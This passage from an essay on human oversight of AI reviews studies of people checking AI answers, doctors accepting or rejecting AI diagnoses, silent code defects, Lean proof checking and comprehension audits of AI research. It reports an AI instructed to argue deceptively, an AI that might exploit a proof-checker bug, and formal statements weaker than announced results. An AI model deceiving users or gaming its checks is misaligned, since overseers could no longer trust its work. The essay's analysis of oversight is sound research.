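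| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with it | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it | 7.3 points higher with help |
| Question split up by Gemini | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with it | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it | 11.5 points higher with help |

People who had the AI's help gave the right answer far less often when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer is needed. Their judgements had become more like the AI's. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an employer who looked only at that figure would have seen no harm.

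On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top answer, so Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them, or the wrong answer may have looked better to people too.

On one question, the AI gave a sensible reason that misled the people it was helping. A user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and people had to say which of two replies the user preferred. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three people who judged without help correctly chose that reply. The AI objected that the film had nothing to do with the question, and all six people who had its help chose the other reply. The film had presumably come up earlier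 in the conversation, which neither the people nor the AI could see.

The comparison between people with and without help is observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On some factual questions, the assistant couldn't search the web but the AI they scored it against could, which probably made the help look worse. They also picked tasks on which AI did fairly badly, and neither model was among the strongest by late 2026. With a more accurate AI, people would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

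The gap between 65.3% and 78.0% is useful only if somebody can tell when to believe the people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence measures, ways of adjusting them and sources of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better overall. One reason is that the AI was often consistently wrong. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A company that asks for human review only when its AI seems unsure would not send those cases to a person.

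### Doctors who ignored good advice

Doctors can also make mistakes by disregarding correct AI answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

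The doctors may not have received the same advice that GPT-4 produced when it worked alone, although the result became well known as a sign that doctors waste good advice. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors typed their own questions, and more than half of the doctors had used the chatbot less than once a month, if at all. The trial didn't measure whether the doctors saw the right answer and rejected it.

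The trial dates from late 2023, and several later ones found that AI did help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients rather than what was wrong with them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 set up to work through a case with the doctor. Doctors scored 85% or 82%, depending on how they worked with it, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

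In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had doctors diagnose difficult kidney cases with or without GPT-5. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the three the doctor named. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time and doctors with it 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. AI helped the doctors a great deal, but they would have been right about 20 percentage points more often if they had accepted GPT-5's answers.

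This trial does show doctors rejecting right answers. Each doctor in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected their answers in 85 of these cases and were still wrong in the other 93. This supports Blease's claim that doctors mostly go wrong by overriding AI rather than by trusting it too much.

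The trial provides little evidence of how well the doctors would have resisted mistaken suggestions. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the answers that started out right, and GPT-5 was usually right as well, so few of the doctors who gave them can have faced a mistaken suggestion.

The doctors in the AI group also did worse than the other group even before they saw the suggestion, getting 25.4% right compared with 37.2%. They were somewhat less experienced, and the difference may be partly chance. They may also have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If so, the first answer a doctor gives while waiting for the AI is a poor measure of what she could do alone.

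None of this shows that GPT-5 should diagnose kidney patients by itself. Somebody had already gathered the facts of each case and written them up around a single diagnosis, which is much of a doctor's work. The doctors without AI had no other reference material, so AI would probably help less in a hospital than it did in the trial.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice also had a large effect on how well doctors judged radiology cases. Doctors did not clearly benefit from a language model's standard answer (5 points better than doctors without AI, with a margin of error of about 7) or from a list of possible diagnoses.

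### Doctors who followed bad advice

In other experiments, researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

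More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were not reliable. The figures probably exaggerate the danger, because they compare accuracy when the advice was wrong with accuracy when it was correct, so part of the drop comes from losing useful help. The AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which would make it far worse than those in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the ratings.

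Doctors trained in AI literacy can still be misled by an AI's errors. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly gave some of them a language model's ordinary suggestions and gave the others suggestions with serious deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

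Training may do more to help doctors use good advice than to help them catch bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues mention a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. A course that teaches doctors to take advice more readily could help them when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong, so a fair test would need to include both correct and incorrect advice.

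An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, they typically found 71% when working without the AI, but only 39% when working with it. The study was small and included many more AI errors than would occur in a real clinic. If its figures applied to the imaginary clinic, though, equally skilled doctors would find about seven of the ten cancers the AI misses if they read the scans on their own, and about four if they saw the AI's marks.

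The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The difficulty of checking the advice seems to matter more than its source, since people are more likely to defer to an AI when its answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a scan in a few seconds, but to check a diagnosis she may have to repeat most of the reasoning behind it.

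### Checking an agent's work

People who use AI usually intend to check it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed AI answers about short videos to 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students. After 59% of the answers, participants said they would use the AI for a similar task but verify its answers. After about 12%, they said they would hand the task over completely, and they leaned further towards handing it over as the session went on. The study gave them no later task, so it did not measure whether they would actually check.

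In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. Some of the code had a "silent" defect, meaning that it passed the automatic tests supplied with the task but broke one of the written requirements. They warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee that the code was correct. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

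In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't have revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should be zero.

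The researchers traced where people got stuck:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect by other routes. The most common failure was checking in a general way without asking what might be wrong with this particular piece of code. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the person didn't see what it meant. People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

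People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). This somewhat supports the idea that employers should watch for falling review times, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would catch a defect.

People seemed more alert after an obvious failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the difference could be partly chance. Learning their results may have helped more. People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had told them how their earlier code had done,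 though practice could also explain the improvement.

### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether American psychology students would notice if an AI kept giving wrong answers. The students answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the AI was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others.

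When nobody told the students the correct answers, the AI's record made no difference. In the fifth conversation, about a question they had been unsure of, 90% of the students whose AI had always been right accepted its answer, as did 89% of those whose AI had always been wrong. In a later experiment, the AI used the fifth conversation to argue for the wrong answer to the question each student had most confidently answered correctly. It persuaded 38% of the students it had previously told the truth and 48% of those it had always misled, a difference that could be due to chance.

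Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation were much better at telling the assistants apart. The AI that had always been wrong now persuaded only 21% of them to give up the right answer, while the AI that had always been right persuaded 67% when it made its first mistake. Its good record had made the students more vulnerable to that mistake, which is worrying for anyone who relies on people to catch an excellent AI's rare errors.

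An assistant that is trying to deceive its user is an extreme case, and the students had agreed not to look anything up. The AI changed the minds of 42% of the students when it could argue for its answer, and 17% when it gave no reasons. Real users who can consult another source, or who know the subject well, should do better. Even so, the experiments suggest that using an AI for a long time doesn't by itself teach people how reliable it is. The clinic's doctors find out late about the cancers the AI misses, so they could easily come to trust it too much.

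### What a human check is worth

People who hold the outcome view can fairly say that human review is often no safeguard. In the kidney trial, doctors who had the final say got much worse results than GPT-5 did alone. The programmers confidently approved faulty code. A law or company policy requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't ensure that she corrects more errors than she adds, which gets harder as the AI improves. Somebody who cares about patients should want evidence that the check works before insisting on it.

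People who hold the oversight view can reply that these experiments mostly tested bad ways for people to work with AI. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study knew the answers to more than a third of the questions the AI got wrong, and the British mammogram readers could find most of the cancers the AI missed. Both groups lost much of that advantage when they could see the AI's suggestions as they worked. In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists alone. So a person who fails to catch an AI's error may still have something to contribute.

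It is less clear which arrangement would work better. The doctors in the kidney trial gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but they kept their wrong answers about half the time. Answering first may have made them less willing to change their minds, but we can't tell because the trial had no group that saw the AI's suggestion first. Another idea is to show people the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its verdict.

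Unlike many other workplaces, the clinic doesn't need to know in advance whether to believe the doctor or the AI. It can have both read every scan separately and call a woman back for another test if either sees something suspicious. If the doctors found seven of the ten cancers the AI missed, the clinic would find 97 in a hundred. But there would also be more false alarms. If the doctor and the AI each wrongly flagged 15 healthy women in a thousand, the clinic might call back as many as 30. It would also have to pay doctors to read every scan. For a treatment plan or a legal opinion, there is often no further test to settle a disagreement, so somebody has to decide whether to believe the person or the AI. None of the methods Shi and colleagues tried could do that reliably.

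## Does checking the work require the skill of doing it?

A person who has never factored a number can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97, because she only has to multiply. To find those factors herself, she might have to try 22 smaller primes before reaching 83. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product within a lifetime. If all work were like this, people could hand it to AI, forget how to do it, and still catch every mistake.

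Checking legal strategy, by contrast, takes most of the work of forming it. Suppose an AI advises a company to refuse a settlement and go to trial. A lawyer can quickly confirm that the cases it cites exist, but to judge the advice itself, she has to estimate how the witnesses will come across, what the judge will allow, and how much the other side would pay to avoid a verdict. Even the verdict won't settle whether the advice was good, since the company could win or lose either way.

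A doctor at the clinic can quickly check a spot that the AI has marked, much as she could check a factorization. But when the AI marks nothing, checking is more like judging a legal strategy, because she has to search the whole scan just as she would without the AI. Doctors who had lost the skill of searching might still be good at dismissing false alarms, but they would be little help in finding the ten cancers that the AI misses.

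### How a proof checker works

Mathematics looks like the ideal subject for machine checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician might write 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). In Lean, she needs a definition of "even" as twice some whole number. Her proof then has to replace the two numbers with 2*m* and 2*n*, apply the rule for factoring out the 2, and give *m* + *n* as the number whose double is the sum.

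Lean can fill in routine steps for her, but Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. It checks the ten-millionth line as strictly as the first, which no human reader could do. Anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to take a company's word for the mathematics. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) made this point about an AI proof on the motion of fluids.

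In practice, anyone who runs the check needs a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that Anthropic asked for an opinion on 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

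The kernel can also have faults. In 2026, Lean had a "soundness bug", which could let it accept a proof of something false. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit such a bug. People can guard against this by running the proof through a second, independently written checker. But a human reader's skill now adds very little to checking whether each step follows.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

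Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

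People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too narrow is more dangerous. If it covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat himself could have written, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed the whole theorem. So somebody has to read the statement and know what it should be.

A competent reader can check the formal statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute, but for other theorems this can be a large job. The Xena blog reports that a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines just to state, because Lean's main library lacks some of the definitions. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines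 of AI-written definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the ones that matter. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. A wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list, and the theorem would then be false and could not be proved. But the proof could still work if an error only made the list too long.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later counted about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, for which the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. In one case, the paper settles a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, while the code proves a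 corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but someone who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

### The Yang–Mills committee

The most careful human check so far was of a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the force that binds quarks together. In 2026, an OpenAI system gave the first proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts then examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in late November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced," because a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid.

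OpenAI's work had two problems that Lean could not have detected. The formal theorem it offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the construction passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

This is good evidence for the oversight view, though it is only one case and the AI's mathematics turned out to be sound. The experts corrected a mismatch between the theorem and its description. Earlier in the month, Douglas and colleagues had said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This required knowing what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, and they were unusually well qualified. David Gross shared a Nobel Prize for work on the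 strong force, and Arthur Jaffe helped write the official description of the prize problem that the theorem partly solves.

None of the five had managed to construct the theory themselves, so people can check work they couldn't have done. But the committee took weeks to assess one submission, and OpenAI had given it others, which were released on 25 November marked "unassessed".

An AI might learn to do this part of the checking too. It could compare a formal statement with the textbooks, list the ways the statement might be too weak, and test each one. That would help a great deal, but the statement is correct only if it matches what people meant by the problem, so at some point a person has to judge whether it does.

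### Proofs that nobody understands

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Suppose you want to split a social network into two teams with as many friendships as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing noticeably more is as hard as solving a whole class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method.

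A day later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate, but almost no human appeared to have understood it or any of the other new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, is a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for most of her career. She wrote that the paper containing the proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It mentioned earlier work without explaining how that work could be used when known results seemed to rule it out, and its citations were often irrelevant. She found it impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component was supposed to achieve, it combined claims from all over the paper to answer her.

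If a human stranger had sent Moshkovitz that paper, these would have been good reasons to put it aside. Experts rely on such signs because they can't check every line of everything they receive. Here the signs were misleading, and Lean was a more reliable test of validity than an expert's sense of what a sound paper looks like. This case supports the view that only correct results matter.

Moshkovitz's reaction also included judgments that Lean can't provide. She recognised the proof used a completely new kind of code (a way of representing information so that a few spot checks reveal errors). She suspected there might still be a proof using a more natural code. Nobody knows yet whether she is right, but a guess like this can start a research project, and hers came from years of attempting the problem.

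The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was an even clearer case of people knowing that a theorem was true before anyone could explain why. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Lean's library already contains this function, so the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state and there is little doubt about what the theorem says. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community independently ran the code and that it passed.

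### Thurston's objection

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and couldn't learn that from the computer's work, and that doubts about the theorem had little to do with it.

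Thurston also drew on his own career. As a young man, he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His success drove people out of the subject, with mathematicians advising students to stay away and saying that Thurston was cleaning it out. He concluded that he had given people answers when they also wanted a way of thinking, and had left them few theorems to earn credit for proving. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas and building up the background others would need. He proved fewer theorems than he might have, but many more people took up the subject.

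Someone who cares only about correct results can reasonably reply that a checked proof is enough for anyone who just wants to use the theorem. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Few of those who rely on the classification of finite simple groups have worked through its original proof, which runs to thousands of pages. An engineer who needs to know that a method works can use the theorem just as well if no one understands it.

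Knowing that a proof is correct isn't enough for someone who wants to use its ideas to find the next result. Thurston's objection is partly practical, because a new method can help with problems its inventor never considered, but only if somebody understands how it works. This argument is weaker if AI can extract the ideas from its own proofs and apply them without us. The remaining argument would be that human understanding is good in itself, which Thurston mostly assumes in his essay rather than defends.

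Thurston also thought people were rather bad at checking that an argument is formally correct, but good at sensing where it might be weak, because they think about the ideas behind the symbols. Lean is excellent at the first task and can't do the second. A mathematician who gave up line-by-line checking would lose a skill that people were never very good at, and she could spend the time looking for weaknesses in the ideas, which is still hard for machines.

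### What mathematicians made of it

Leech and colleagues wondered whether 6 October was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. They noted that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which they considered normal for research at this level. Despite her complaints, Moshkovitz thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out. She also expected mathematicians to learn a lot from what she called "the aliens".

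Early-career mathematicians were gloomier. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT's mathematics department surveyed doctoral students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 replies. According to DeepTech, nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation. Among those who used AI in their research, over half disliked using it. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, often because they feared falling behind others in publishing.

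These replies came before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since. But people passed the questionnaire to one another, and worried people were probably more likely to fill it in. People who say they may leave also don't always do so. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, Romero (2026) still takes the replies to show what a dying field looks like.

As in Thurston's experience, students seem to be avoiding a subject where somebody else is proving the theorems. Established researchers feel the pressure too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a major result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Thurston could change how he worked, and an AI company might similarly publish readable explanations with its proofs, but it couldn't give a student credit for a theorem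 its system had already proved.

### When one AI reviews another

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A company that wants a machine to check an AI's legal advice or research plan usually has to ask another AI, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

In their comparison of people and AI models, Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation. Suppose that one reviewer is wrong with probability *p*, another with probability *q*, and both are wrong together with probability *b*. The correlation between their errors is

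φ = (*b* − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The score for shared errors is 0 if two answerers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. It was 0.60 for the two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for a model and a group of people.

Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a second reviewer also gets 100 wrong.

| Second reviewer | Correlation of errors | Of the AI's 100 errors, how many the reviewer also gets wrong | How many the reviewer gets right |
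| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One whose errors are unrelated to the AI's | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| One like the people in the study | 0.41 | 47 | 53 |
| One like the other model | 0.60 | 64 | 36 |

The second model correctly answers 36 of the questions that the first got wrong, so a machine reviewer is still useful. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expected number would be 90. A person's errors also overlap with the AI's, probably in part because some questions are hard for everyone, but a person with the same error rate would correctly answer about 50% more of these questions than the second model.

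This calculation may overstate how well people would do in practice. It assumes that people and AI models have the same error rate, but the best models now make far fewer mistakes than most people on many tasks. People who know the right answer can also still miss the AI's error, especially if they see its reasoning first. Shi and colleagues tested only two models, and other pairs might have more or less in common. A second AI costs little, so it could be worth using even if it catches fewer errors per question than a person would.

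The figures suggest that it is better to choose a reviewer by whether it is likely to miss the same errors as the AI than by whether it is human. Lean is a machine, but it is an excellent check on an AI's proofs because it follows fixed rules and is unlikely to repeat the AI's mistakes. Running a program is a similar check on code. A second language model may have been trained on much of the same text as the first and miss the same errors. A doctor who learned to read scans from the AI's marks might miss them too. If so, the next generation of human reviewers could be less useful than the current one, even if they score equally well.

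### Examining the researchers

AI companies face the problem of checking AI's work in their own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI already writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm the people overseeing it long before the work becomes too hard for experts to follow. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

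In October 2026, they proposed testing the people instead of the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and call in the people responsible for it. The meeting would resemble the oral defence of a doctoral thesis, and nobody could use AI to answer. The researchers would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, but would need only good familiarity with the main findings. No one would have to know everything, as long as somebody understood each important part.

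If they failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they had corrected the failure. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues say that no published scheme for overseeing advanced AI requires humans to understand the work before development can continue. Regulators already require such proof of knowledge in other fields, for example from nuclear reactor operators.

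An oral examination has an advantage over asking people to sign off on code, because the programmers who confidently approved faulty code in the earlier experiment might have struggled to explain what it would do with a refund. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred to machines less. The prospect of an audit might therefore help even in the many cases that auditors never select.

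But someone can explain a system's design well and still overlook the one line that is wrong. An audit measures understanding, so a company would also need to find out, perhaps by planting errors, whether the people who pass it catch more of them. The proposal also exempts researchers from explaining why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry understands, which is often very little. And the auditors need to know enough to recognise a fluent but empty answer. If they came to depend on AI to tell them what to ask, the audits would have the same weakness they are supposed to expose.

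Evidence for the problem is also easier to find than evidence for the remedy. Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the code may have become more repetitive and needed less discussion. Bodkin and colleagues report no trial of the audits.

### The critic who can't cook

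Comprehension audits depend on people being able to understand work they didn't do. A bolder claim is that judging is a separate skill, so people could stop doing the work and still be good judges of it. The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, points out that a football coach is often a mediocre player, and that a good editor can say what is wrong with a novel she could never have written. On this account, doing the work is only one way of learning to judge it, and students could learn to judge proofs without writing any, as long as someone made them practice judging and corrected their mistakes.

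The Yang–Mills committee supports the first half of this claim, since it judged a proof that none of its members could have produced. The everyday examples are less convincing. A restaurant critic doesn't need to cook because most of what she judges is on the plate. But she can't taste that the chicken was left out on a warm counter overnight, and a kitchen inspector has to know how kitchens work to find that out. A mediocre footballer has still played a lot of football. These examples show that a judge can be worse at the work than the person she judges, but they don't show that she can judge it without ever having done any.

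Rousse and Scapini are more cautious in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026). They agree that people increasingly have to judge work they couldn't have done, and think doing this well is a new kind of expertise. But they argue that the necessary judgement has come from years of practice, often in the junior jobs that AI now threatens. They build on Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's theory that novices follow explicit rules, while experts with long experience see directly what a situation calls for. An experienced nurse, for example, may notice that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it.

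The main example is Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain. Her employer gave her three months to build a system for analysing revenue with software she had never used. At first she pasted in code that ChatGPT wrote for her, and it failed. She made progress when she began asking ChatGPT to explain the steps and comparing the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She once noticed that it had given her figures for the whole financial year when she had asked for particular days.

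Maya caught the error because she knew from 15 years of doing the accounts what the revenue should look like. Her case therefore supports carlolc less than it might seem to, even though she still can't program as a trained programmer can. Her check also covered only the figures, so it wouldn't have shown whether the code exposed the company's data to outsiders. When the AI kept giving her circular answers, a financial controller in Mexico City who had faced the same problem showed her how to organise the data.

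One case from a consulting job that Rousse or Scapini led can't show how people in general learn to judge. Other researchers also dispute the Dreyfus theory, including the psychologist Fernand Gobet, who thinks it badly underestimates how much experts analyse and search. More importantly, even if people have always learned judgement by doing the work, that may be because nobody had much reason to teach it another way. Carlolc could be right that a course in judging, with plenty of correction, would work as well.

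Whether such a course is possible depends on how trainees' answers can be corrected. The clinic could show trainees old scans with the AI's marks, ask what the AI had missed, and correct their answers from the biopsy records. Students looking for the faulty step in a proof could check their answers with Lean. Neither group would need a teacher who had learned the old way. No record of right answers exists for a legal strategy, or for whether a formal definition captures a physical theory, so trainees in those fields have to learn from people with good judgement, who acquired it by arguing cases or doing physics.

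Rousse and Scapini therefore want employers to protect some jobs for beginners. They suggest limited assignments with real consequences, regular review by experienced people, and shared collections of AI failures to learn from. Beginners would use AI from the start, under a mentor who made sure they developed judgement and didn't just pass on its output. This would cost money, and according to studies they cite, employers are hiring fewer juniors in the occupations most exposed to AI (researchers still disagree about why). An employer also has little reason to pay for training if its best people can leave for a rival, so firms may all prefer to hire experienced people trained elsewhere.

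Mathematical physicists may not have long to find an answer. Gross and Jaffe are in their eighties, and they learned what a quantum field theory is by trying for decades to build and understand such theories. Their successors on any future committee will probably have spent much of their careers reading AI-written proofs. They may learn as much that way, especially if AI explains the proofs well, but nobody has yet trained a mathematical physicist like that.

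## How much human skill should be kept in reserve?

Practicing without AI keeps a clinic's doctors ready in case the AI fails, but it takes up time that patients need. People who worry about deskilling usually say that workers need some practice, but they rarely say how much.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a way to work out how much human skill to keep in reserve. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper defines verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. It models an organisation that looks for errors using both people and an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. At the clinic, the AI is the checker, and an undetected cancer is a missed error.

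### Measuring how well people catch errors

A doctor who called every woman back for more tests would never miss a cancer, but her readings of the scans would be useless. To measure her skill, the clinic needs both the share of cancers she catches and her false-alarm rate, the share of healthy scans she wrongly flags. Psychologists combine the two in a number called d′ ("d-prime").

If she scored every scan for how suspicious it looks, the scores of healthy scans would form a bell curve around some average, and the scores of scans with cancer would form another around a higher average. d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out scores are). If d′ is 0, she can't tell the two kinds of scan apart, and by the time it reaches 3, the curves overlap very little.

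She flags every scan that scores above some cut-off. If she may flag only 5% of healthy scans, her cut-off has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the healthy average. If she also has to catch 90% of cancers, their average score has to be another 1.282 above the cut-off. So she needs

d′ = 1.645 + 1.282 ≈ 2.93.

If her d′ were only 1.645, the average cancer would score exactly at the cut-off, and she would catch half of them.

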